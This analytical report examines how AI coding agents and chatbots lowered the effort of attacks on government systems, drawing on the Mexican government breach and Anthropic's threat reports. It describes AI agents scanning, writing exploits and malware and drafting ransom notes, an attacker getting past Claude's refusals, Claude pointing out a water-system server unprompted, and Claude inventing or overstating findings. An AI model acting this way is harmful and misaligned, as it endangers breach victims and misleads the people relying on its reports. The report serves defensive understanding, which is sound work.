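# How AI assistants lower the effort of reconnaissance and exploit development in attacks on public-sector systems

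## What does it mean to say that an AI assistant makes an intrusion easier?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, that a company sells for everyday or professional work. Since 2025, people breaking into government networks have used such assistants to survey their targets, write small programs and revise attack code. The targets are public-sector systems, meaning computer systems run by or for a government body, including those of courts, tax offices, town halls and public utilities.

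Attack software built around the same kind of AI has spread as well. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that by November 2026 the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, attackers still use the same techniques and target the same flaws, but they work faster and against more organisations. If that is right, "easier" mostly refers to how much less effort a familiar kind of break-in takes than the same attacker would have needed without the AI.

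### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to whatever the attacker came for. The usual vocabulary comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods under the name ATT&CK. The catalogue has fifteen "tactics", each of them a goal that an attacker pursues along the way. (Older reports count fourteen. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the organisation split the tactic of evading defences into hiding from them and breaking them.)

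An intruder first gathers information about the target and assembles the accounts, servers and programs needed for the attack. The intruder then gets in and runs code on one of the target's machines. Once inside, the intruder secures the foothold, acquires higher permissions, steals passwords, looks around and moves on to other machines, while evading or disabling the defenders' tools and staying in contact with the machines already under control. Finally, the intruder collects the interesting data and copies it out, or alters or destroys something. Real intrusions rarely follow this order, because attackers return to earlier steps and skip others.

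Reconnaissance opens the chain. It means finding out what systems a target has, what they run and where they might be weak. In DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, the term also takes in the names and email addresses of staff. (Looking around continues after entry, but MITRE files that separately, under "discovery".)

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses that flaw. Exploit development is the work of writing, testing and revising that code. It mostly happens before the intruder gets in, so it belongs to what MITRE calls resource development. An intruder who is already inside may need another exploit to gain higher permissions.

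Every stage of an intrusion involves tedious jobs, such as sorting a long list of machines or copying ten thousand records, that can be automated with short programs called scripts. An assistant that is merely good at office programming can therefore help at every stage. This also makes misuse hard to block because, as DFRLab pointed out, the output that a malicious hacker wants often looks much like the output that anyone else wants.

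The time an assistant saves on one step does not show how much easier it makes the whole intrusion. In a hypothetical three-week intrusion with two days of reconnaissance, an assistant that did the reconnaissance instantly would shorten the total by less than a tenth. But if the intruder could not have completed the exploit alone, help with that step allows the intrusion to succeed, an effect that hours saved do not measure.

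### Time, skill, money and people

"Effort" includes at least time, skill, money and the number of people. AI can reduce one of these without changing the others. Suppose a tenant who knows both Spanish and English needs to translate a ten-page lease. The work takes an evening by hand but half an hour with a chatbot, most of it spent checking. The tenant saves time but needs the same skill, because only someone who knows both languages will notice if the draft gets the notice period wrong. The tenant saves no money, having never planned to hire a translator, and the job takes one person either way.

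A neighbour who knows no Spanish can also use the same chatbot to produce a translated lease, which they could not have done before, but they cannot tell whether the translation is right.

In June 2023, DFRLab asked four people, three of whom had never written code, to work through online hacking exercises with the help of either ChatGPT or Google Search. The results suggested that a chatbot can get novices to working code and commands more quickly, but that they are badly placed to catch its false answers. The sample was tiny, and that version of ChatGPT is long obsolete. Still, getting an answer faster is different from being able to do the job, and later studies have measured the two separately, including *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which measured completion and speed.

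The number of people needs some care. It can mean the hands that a single intrusion takes, or the people in the world who could attempt one at all. If an assistant lets one person do the work of a team of four, that is a saving of labour. If it lets a thousand people try who could not have tried before, no individual attacker has saved anything, yet defenders face more attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts the total into a formula:

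volume uplift = (attempts with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts without AI × attackers without AI)

Attempts here are counted per attacker, so the volume of attacks also depends on the number of attackers. If each attacker makes twice as many attempts in a year and the number of attackers grows by half, the volume triples (2 × 1.5 = 3). The two factors raise different concerns. DFRLab associated tools that help newcomers become attackers with a surge of opportunistic crime, and tools that strengthen experts with espionage by states.

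### Uplift, and the question "compared with what?"

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better, faster or more cheaply a person does a task with AI than they would without it. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe it for a real intrusion, because the attacker carried out the intrusion only once, with the AI. The cleanest way to estimate it is a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI.

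The word "uplift" is a little loaded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it presupposes a positive effect, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer because some studies find no improvement from AI access. The guidelines recommend specifying the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual every time. This makes sentences clunky, but a reader can learn very little from "20 per cent uplift" if any of the four is missing.

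When people say that an AI assistant makes an intrusion easier, they most often leave out what the attacker could have done without it. An attacker without an assistant still has search engines, public write-ups of known flaws, free scanning tools and attack code written by more skilled people. Hackers have an old insult, "script kiddie", for someone who depends on that borrowed code. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, note that such attackers could not previously exploit even known vulnerabilities without borrowed code. Some of them could do so when they had it.

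Suppose 2 in 100 beginners can break into a practice system with no help, 30 can with search engines and free tools, and 36 can with those and an assistant. Defenders should care about the 6 percentage points that the assistant adds to what beginners already have. Comparing against no help makes the assistant appear to add 34 points, but 28 of those come from the search engines and free tools.

In practice, studies compare AI against different baselines. Paskov and colleagues interviewed sixteen people who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that some control groups got basic internet search while others got human experts or alternative software. One interviewee, using studies of Copilot as an example, noted that programmers already had autocomplete before that AI tool existed. Another expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, because people in the control group can open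 a chatbot in another window. Where AI does help, such cheating makes the measured uplift too small.

The baseline also changes over time, because last year's AI is part of this year's ordinary toolkit. A study that compares a new assistant with the previous one may find a small effect, and so may the next study, even as the total change since 2022 grows large. Comparing successive models helps a company decide whether to release its next one, but a town government that wants to know how its attackers have changed needs a comparison with 2022.

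### Chatbots, coding agents and attack frameworks

A chatbot replies in text, so the person using it has to run each command and paste any error message back in. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, runs commands itself, reads the results and continues. An agentic offensive framework, to use CISA's term, is software that connects a language model to attack tools and automates stages of an intrusion. "Agentic" has no sharp boundary. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* borrows IBM's definition, a system that can accomplish a specific goal "with limited supervision", which doesn't specify how much supervision counts as limited.

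Evidence about one of these tools does not necessarily apply to another, because the user does a different share of the work with each. A person using a chatbot is involved in every step, so a study of people using chatbots measures the person and the chatbot together, and a confused beginner can fail even when the chatbot's answer is good. A coding agent runs its own code and gets the error messages back, so the user is spared some of the checking that DFRLab's beginners could not do.

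In tests by RAND, an American research organisation, human participants almost never solved the harder practice challenges, even with help from 2025 chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to a coding agent, which solved every one in under an hour with only light human oversight. The chatbot results were therefore out of date within months as evidence that AI was of little use to a novice attacker. However, the agent also ran on newer models than the chatbots had, which must account for some of the difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of tool.

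Drawing conclusions about ordinary assistants from attack frameworks is just as risky. An intruder who succeeds with a framework does so partly because of the people who built attack tools into it, and might have failed with a standard chatbot. The date of the evidence also matters. DFRLab's study found no evidence yet that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention, but CISA now describes software that automates stages of real attacks.

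### Why public-sector systems are exposed

Governments run a lot of old software. The UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) estimates that 28 per cent of the government's technology is "legacy", and therefore highly vulnerable to attack. The plan also acknowledges that the UK will miss its 2030 target for making every government organisation resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies the eleven federal systems most in need of replacement. They were between 23 and 60 years old, and seven of them had known vulnerabilities.

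Public bodies can also be slow to install patches for known flaws. A British monitoring service scans 6,000 of them and alerts those with a problem. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reports that the median time from alert to fix fell from 50 days to 8 for faults in the internet's address system, and from 53 days to 32 for other vulnerabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) records that 56 per cent of Australian federal entities reached the government's benchmark level for patching applications in 2025, up from 45 per cent a year earlier.

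How much an attacker gains by building an exploit faster depends on how quickly the defender patches. Suppose that building an exploit takes ten days by hand and two with an AI assistant, and that attacker and defender learn of the flaw on the same day. A public body that patches after 32 days would be open to attack for 22 days if the attacker worked by hand and 30 if the attacker used the assistant. A body that patches after 8 days would be safe from this exploit in the first case and open to attack for 6 days in the second. The assistant makes a bigger difference to the body that patches quickly, because the slower one was already exposed.

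Lower effort could also make more small public bodies worth attacking. The United States had 91,438 local governments in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report*, and a rural water or fire district is unlikely to employ a security specialist. An attacker may once have thought such a district hardly worth an afternoon's work, but might target it if the work took ten minutes.

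Attackers can find valuable data in government systems because citizens usually cannot refuse to give the state their details. A single breach at the Pentagon exposed sensitive data, including Social Security numbers, on nearly three million people (ABC News, *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people*, 2026). These figures show that easier attacks could expose a lot of government data, but not that governments are worse defended than private companies.

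### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how much effort AI saves, and each has its own blind spot.

- Recovered attacker files, as in the breach of Mexican government systems, let investigators follow what an intruder asked for and what came back. They cannot show how the same person would have fared without the assistant, and attackers who leave their files lying around may not be typical.
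- Provider disclosures are AI companies' reports on misuse among their own users. The company can see the conversations, but often not what happened at the other end: the actual impact of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is unknown, as IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes. A company also has no view of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.
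- Official warnings establish that the agencies handling incidents are meeting the practice in real networks. They tend to be short on numbers. A CISA spokesperson would not give a count of the federal agencies affected, reports Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.
- Trials with human participants estimate the counterfactual directly. Their weakness is realism, since students and professionals stand in for criminals and, as Paskov and colleagues heard from their interviewees, the exercises cover only a few of the routes that an attacker could take.
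- Tests of models without a human participant are quick to repeat, and show what a tool can do on its own. Many use capture-the-flag challenges, practice targets with a hidden token that proves the solver got in. Nobody is defending those targets, which is why Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond.
- Breach and crime statistics are the only evidence on whether attacks are rising overall. They seldom record whether the attacker used AI, and they miss a great deal: only 35 per cent of Australian federal entities told the Australian Signals Directorate that they had reported at least half of the incidents they saw on their networks.

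## What does the record of the Mexican government breach show?

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, to help break into nine Mexican government bodies. The intruder left the working files where other people could find them. Nobody has publicly named the intruder.

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, came across the files while testing new ways to monitor hackers online, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove*, a Bloomberg story. The files included long conversations between the attacker and Claude about the break-ins. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates Gambit's first blog post to 24 February 2026 and its technical report to 10 April.

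The case is good publicity for Gambit, a young security company, so it matters whether anyone else has seen the evidence. Most of the coverage repeats Gambit's two texts and adds no independent evidence. Gambit brought in Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine part of the evidence, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* presents the results. The nearest thing to an independent account is Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*. Trend Micro found a server that the attacker had left exposed, read the conversations on it, and used technical traces from Gambit's report to confirm that both firms were looking at the same group. All three companies sell security products.

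### Seven weeks, nine bodies

The attacker had been preparing since November 2025, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report by another security company. An early target was the federal tax authority, known as the SAT. Claude turned down some of the attacker's requests, at the start and again later, but about 40 minutes after the first refusal the attacker was running commands on a live government server. (The 40 minutes include the time it took to get the exploit working.)

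In the conversations Trend Micro read, the attacker got into six government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January. By the end of the campaign, the attacker could look up taxpayers in the SAT's live systems and forge tax certificates with real data.

SOCRadar lists the nine bodies and the main losses that Gambit reported for each:

| Body | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, access to 305 servers |
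| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, thousands of staff credentials |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, control of virtual-server infrastructure |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
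| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 vendor bid records |
| Tamaulipas state government | Control of the system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Break-in at an email server |

The breaches at the nine agencies varied widely in severity, so treating them all like the worst entry in this table would overstate the damage. The SAT lost data on a national scale, while the health department's entry is a single email server. Gambit estimated that the attacker could have reached tens of millions of records at the electoral institute, but the attacker copied out 13,800.

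### How much of it the AI did

The attacker sent Claude Code 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and Claude Code ran 5,317 commands in response. Claude generated about 75 per cent of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines. The two accounts of Gambit's report agree on these figures, though Live Science rounds them.

The attacker sent roughly 32 prompts a session and 22 a day on average, few enough for one person to manage alongside a job. Each prompt produced about five commands. With a chatbot that only returned text, the attacker would have had to run all 5,317 commands by hand.

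The 75 per cent figure is easier to misread because it is a share of commands, and people tend to quote it as a share of the work. Listing a folder's contents and taking over a server can each count as one command. A decision to switch from one ministry to another takes a single line of typing but may matter more than a hundred commands. If the 5,317 commands are the 75 per cent, then about 1,800 more came from the attacker's own typing or from ordinary tools, which is not negligible.

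The work that went to the assistants falls under four headings.

- **Surveying.** Claude helped to scan the SAT's public-facing machines for weaknesses, and later mapped networks from the inside.
- **Scripting.** Gambit recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts.
- **Revising exploits.** The attacker had 20 exploits, written for 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. In one logged stretch, Claude edited a script eight times in seven minutes.
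- **Sorting data.** GPT-4.1 processed technical information from 305 of the SAT's internal servers and turned it into 2,597 structured reports, or between eight and nine per server. The attacker then gave those reports to Claude.

The human attacker set the goal, which according to Gambit was to collect as many government identities as possible, and prepared and supervised the operation. Trend Micro found that the attacker never fully handed the operation over to the agent, used it "primarily as an assistant", and interrupted and corrected it when it went off course.

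Others describe the same logs differently. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* quotes Gambit's claim that AI "functioned as the operational team". Check Point, another security company, called it "the operational core of the attack". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Claude did most of the typing while the attacker made most of the decisions, and which of these is called the core depends on whether one counts hours or judgement. Claude also had some part in the decisions, since the attacker asked it which other systems might hold government identities. Gambit's Curtis Simpson told Bloomberg, in the story carried by The Star, that some of the break-ins may therefore have been opportunistic.

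The attacker most likely already understood ordinary office networks, and used AI to work faster on them and to get by on other systems. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* uses the word "amateur", and some evidence supports it. The attacker asked the assistants to explain unfamiliar systems and left the server open to strangers. But the attacker also spent a month preparing and noticed when a coding agent had gone wrong, which both suggest more skill. The beginners in the DFRLab study described earlier were bad at noticing such errors.

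### The water utility in Monterrey

Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack on the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to survey it. One of the machines was a server that passes data between the office and the equipment that runs the water system. Claude identified this server as a valuable target within hours of the break-in, although the attacker had shown no interest in or real knowledge of industrial equipment.

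Claude then made a large batch of automated password guesses against that server. All of them failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial side.

Dragos described the techniques as old and publicly documented, and judged that current AI models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment. It also wrote that claims about autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure go beyond what its investigators see. But the speed of the work impressed its analysts. Claude wrote the attacker's main toolkit inside the network, a 17,000-line program, and kept repairing it as things failed. A separate program for controlling the compromised machines went from a basic version to a polished one in two days. Dragos estimated that work traditionally taking days or weeks took hours.

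(Live Science describes a 17,550-line program as the tool that sent server data to GPT-4.1. Given the length, this is probably the same program, with each account picking out a different function.)

The best estimate from this breach of the effort saved on tool-building is "days or weeks into hours". It deserves some weight because it comes from people who know how long such tools take to write, but it is a professional judgement, and nobody timed a programmer building the same program without Claude. An attacker without Claude also might not have written 17,000 lines of code, since the program's 49 modules drew on publicly available techniques and free toolkits already do many of the same jobs. For an attacker willing to use those toolkits, the time saved would be smaller, and part of the benefit would be stealth. According to Trend Micro, security software recognises well-known hacking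 tools more easily than scripts freshly generated for each task.

Claude found the industrial server in hours, which might have taken a person much longer, but the attacker gained nothing from it because they could not get past the password.

SOCRadar credits the utility's patching, maintenance and password practices with stopping the intruder from spreading further, but Dragos called the compromise of the office network significant. The utility lost a few thousand procurement and bidding records, compared with 195 million at the SAT. The attacker and the assistants were the same in both places, so the difference must come from the targets and from how much effort the attacker put into each. The campaign also targeted companies in finance, aviation and retail. Trend Micro found that some other well-secured victims contained the attacker because the agent could find no way to move to other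 machines.

### Similar attacks in the following months

Two more security teams have described activity that resembles the Gambit case, but it would be a mistake to add their victims to the nine.

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an April 2026 intrusion at a transport organisation. The attackers' infrastructure stayed up into June, and the campaign also affected Mexican federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42's evidence of AI use is less direct than Gambit's. The attackers ran a series of numbered scripts, each of which seemed to fix the previous one's failure, and one of their servers hosted a chat interface for language models. The chat interface is decent evidence, but the numbered scripts are weak evidence by themselves because people also number successive versions of scripts they write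 without AI.

CloudSEK had found an open folder on a server that Unit 42 links to the same activity. CloudSEK attributes it, with medium confidence, to MexicanMafia, a group that had been breaking into Mexican institutions since at least 2024. CloudSEK does not hold that group responsible for the breach that Gambit reported, though it sees overlaps and believes the attackers it studied were following the same path.

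CloudSEK and Unit 42 came to nearly opposite views of the attackers. CloudSEK described a "well-resourced, operationally disciplined group" with its own custom tools. Unit 42 described "a fundamental lack of operational maturity", because the attackers had failed to secure their own server. CloudSEK almost certainly knew about this lapse, since it saw the custom tools only because a server was open. Professionals disagreed this much about skill when looking at overlapping evidence from one campaign, so confident claims that the attacker in the Gambit case was an amateur, or an expert, deserve strong skepticism.

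### Disputed numbers and denials

SOCRadar and Check Point both describe a single operator, while Live Science attributes the attack to "a small group of individuals" and Trend Micro refers to a Spanish-speaking individual or group. Chat logs are poor evidence on this question because two people sharing an account look much like one person. Twenty-two prompts a day could have come from one operator or from three taking turns. The uncertainty matters a good deal for judging how much effort the AI saved, since the claim that "one operator did the work of a team" depends on there having been only one.

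Sources differ on how many government bodies were affected. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, published in early March 2026 by Thailand's cyber incident team, ThaiCERT, lists at least ten government agencies, including a financial institution, as does TechNadu. Accounts that follow Gambit's April report list nine government organisations and no financial institution. The simplest explanation is that Gambit, or its readers, stopped counting the financial institution as a government body.

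The reported 195 million identities cannot be a count of living Mexicans, because Mexico has about 130 million people. The Star more carefully describes documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, and a tax register can contain companies, people who have died and duplicate entries. The figure for the Mexico City civil registry needs even more caution, because 220 million records would come to about 24 for each of the city's roughly nine million residents. Births, marriages and deaths over several generations could account for some of those records, and database rows that do not each correspond to one event could account for more. Live Science quotes a figure of "295 civil records", which surely omits the word "million". Even 295 million would not match 220 million unless it included other registries.

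The totals are at least physically possible. In February, Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. That is about 300 characters for each of the roughly 490 million taxpayer, directory, civil, vehicle and property records in the table, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers, but not for scanned documents.

It is unclear whether some of the reported breaches happened. In February 2026 the SAT said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied being breached and said that only federal networks were affected, which seems at odds with the SAT's statement.

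These denials are not very strong evidence. An intruder with stolen passwords can look like an employee in an access log, and institutions have obvious reasons to hope they weren't breached. CloudSEK recounts that in 2024 the state government of Oaxaca denied a breach of its police data, and the hackers then put their logo on the government's website. But Gambit and Trend Micro both rely on material from the attacker's side, and a language model's report that it copied a database doesn't prove that it did. Trend Micro confirmed the break-ins from its own reading of the conversations, but wrote only that the attacker stole the targeted data "in some cases". The break-ins are well supported, but the exact amount of data stolen is much less certain.

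The AI companies did not dispute that the attacker had used or tried to use their products. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that it trains Claude on examples of misuse, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, included probes that can disrupt misuse. OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to violate its policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts.

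OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. Perhaps the company meant the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, while the reports came through its separate interface for developers. It is also possible that nothing in the reports looked like an attack, since system administrators routinely ask for summaries of how a server is set up.

### Could the attacker have done it without AI?

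Even without Gambit's interpretation, the logs show that the attacker used commercial assistants throughout the campaign, that the commands numbered in the thousands, and that parts of the work went very fast. A second firm read conversations from the same campaign and described the same kind of use.

The claim that one person could not have done this without an AI assistant is an inference. SOCRadar makes a milder version of it, writing that the work would ordinarily take several people. The claim may well be right, but the logs are not enough to confirm it.

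The targets' poor security is a reason for doubt. All 20 exploits were for vulnerabilities that were already public. SOCRadar also lists unsupported systems, reused passwords and poorly separated networks among the weaknesses that let the attacker get in and move through the networks. Such systems are open to many kinds of attackers. A review of trends since 2020 by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) describes repeated incidents across Mexico's federal, state and local institutions.

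In January 2026, at about the same time as the breach Gambit reported, a group called Chronus leaked data from federal, state and party institutions in Mexico. The two incidents were unconnected, but the leak offers a rough comparison. According to TV Azteca, the government's digital agency acknowledged that part of the access came from the misuse of valid usernames and passwords. Attackers who have a working password don't need an AI assistant to write an exploit. TV Azteca also reported that some of the systems involved were more than 20 years old.

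MexicanMafia's 2024 record is even more useful because it predates Claude Code. CloudSEK lists eleven incidents between March and October of that year, most of them at public bodies, and mentions no AI in any of them. The incidents involved 20 gigabytes of material from Mexico City's government, including about 2.1 million emails, and the login details of 162,439 users of the city's court system. The group's leader said that the court breach took "10 to 15 minutes" because the systems were old and unpatched. This is a criminal's boast and may be exaggerated, but attackers could evidently get into a badly maintained Mexican government system, possibly quickly, before anyone had a coding agent to help.

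The pace looks different, however. Eleven incidents in eight months is about one every three weeks, from a group with at least four named members. Gambit's case involved nine bodies in seven weeks, on the face of it four times the rate, and may have been the work of one person. The comparison is crude, because CloudSEK's list mixes real breaches with offers of access and disclosed flaws, some of the claims are disputed, and the group may have done things it never advertised. Gambit's case also became famous because it was unusual. Still, like Dragos's estimate, the comparison suggests that the AI saved labour on a kind of attack that people could already carry out.

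The amount of labour GPT-4.1 saved the attacker is harder to estimate. If a human analyst needed 20 minutes to produce each of the 2,597 server reports, the full set would take about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. But without the model, a sensible intruder would have used free tools to pick out the most promising tenth of the servers and read about only those, which would take around two weeks at the same speed. The saving is therefore closer to two weeks. The attacker may also have found things on the remaining servers that this quicker search would have missed, but nobody outside the investigation can tell how much, if anything.

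The evidence that the assistant reduced the attacker's effort seems strongest where the attacker lacked knowledge. The attacker repeatedly asked about systems they did not understand and used the answers to continue. A search engine could have supplied some of those answers, more slowly. But the assistant also read through a survey of Monterrey's office network and pointed out, without being asked, that one server led towards the water system, which a search engine would not have done. This is probably the clearest instance in the case of an assistant contributing something the attacker would have missed alone, although the attempt got no further than a password prompt.

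## What have AI companies reported about attackers who used their products?

The conversations behind the Mexican breach became public because the attacker left them on an open server. Usually, the company that runs the assistant is the only outsider that can read what an attacker typed. Several of these companies have published some of what they found.

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had mostly used the accounts for research, translation and help with code, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only small gains over ordinary tools. That assessment was probably fair for a chatbot whose user had to run every command. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's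 threat intelligence team, says the attackers Anthropic caught were still copying and pasting from a chat window as late as March 2025. Once they had Claude Code, they began using it to write scripts faster.

### Extortion and spying in the August 2025 report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, collected passwords and wrote malware. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied a file of preferred methods and target priorities, but according to Anthropic, Claude still made some strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few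 were higher. Anthropic did not report whether anybody paid.

Anthropic's full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in a month, across government, healthcare, the emergency services and religious institutions. The company's shorter *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) says the criminal "targeted" them. Neither wording establishes that all 17 were breached. Some of the break-ins did succeed, since the stolen material included government credentials and data from a defence contractor. It is unclear how many public bodies lost anything, and the ransom note and attack summaries that Anthropic published don't resolve this because its team wrote them as simulations. The most detailed account of a government victim is one of these simulated summaries, in which a government financial institution is the main target.

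The same report covers a Chinese actor who spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets. The actor used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst in 12 of the 14 tactics then in the ATT&CK framework. Much of Claude's work was on reconnaissance and exploits, including scanning tools for Vietnamese networks and help interpreting the results. Anthropic wrote that the actor "appears to have compromised" large telecoms providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

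The Vietnamese case got much less attention than the extortion case, but it may be more typical of what governments face. The actor already had expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so Claude sped up work the actor could already do. Anthropic did not estimate how much time this saved.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. It labelled the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for actors it catches abusing AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group and Claude divided the work.

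An operator chose a target. Several copies of Claude Code then surveyed the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested an exploit, and reported back. The operator read the report and decided whether to approve the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, worked out which systems they gave access to, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators had to approve the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and they made the final decision on what data to take.

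Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, getting from the initial scan to a foothold in the network took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

These times are the most useful numbers in the report, but they compare Claude with the operator in the same operation. A defender would rather know how long the operator would have needed without Claude, and Claude's four hours are a poor guide to that. A skilled person with standard tools might have taken two days, or only forty minutes by skipping most of what Claude tried.

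The 80 to 90 per cent figure also excludes the work of building the software that gave Claude its tasks. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built this framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. The more often the group uses it, the less it adds to the effort of each attack. If it took 600 hours to build (an invented figure), that would add 20 hours for each of 30 targets, or 100 hours for each successful break-in if six succeeded. For a group that wanted to break into only one ministry, hiring a good hacker might have been a better choice than building the framework.

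The group went after roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins, with government agencies among the victims. If a handful means four to six, the group succeeded against 13 to 20 per cent of its targets. (CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, which is wrong.)

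The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Klein said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seems to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. A fully automated attack could have continued outside those hours, so the need for human approval probably slowed the group down.

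Klein also thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. This is the only estimate of labour saved in the case. Klein has seen the logs, which makes the estimate much more credible, but works for Anthropic, whose product did the work, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate.

### Objections to the GTG-1002 report

Many security professionals disliked the report, mostly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack such as the addresses of the attackers' machines or the tools they used. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations use these traces to check whether the same attackers have been in their own networks. Without them, a government agency that read about GTG-1002 could not tell whether it was one of the 30. One consultant quoted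 in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations, but a county water authority is unlikely to be among them. Private sharing also does not help readers judge whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

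Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic doesn't really dispute the first point. Its report describes a toolkit made overwhelmingly of open-source programs, with custom work only in the software that tied them together. But Anthropic's main claim was that the attack needed far fewer people than before, which can be true even if none of the techniques were new.

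Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that outsiders still could not tell where the AI had sped up the work and where ordinary tools would have done as well. That distinction matters most for measuring how much effort the AI saved. Free scanners already survey networks automatically, so if Claude mostly ran those scanners, some of the 80 to 90 per cent of the work attributed to it is work that no person would have done by hand anyway.

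Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of tool odd. A Chinese state group could use models of its own in private, so why pick an American product whose maker was likely to notice? She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Later cases make this less convincing. Two more espionage operations, described below, also used Claude after the GTG-1002 report had been all over the news, and neither looks like a message to Washington. Claude may simply have been the most convenient tool. (Any group that did keep its AI in-house would never have appeared in Anthropic's reports.)

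A year later, no reasonable doubt remains that an AI agent can do this kind of work. The best evidence comes from outside the AI companies. Unit 42 read the session logs of an attacker's agent that had accidentally put its own files online. The agent looked for vulnerabilities, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on targets without supervision. It mainly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

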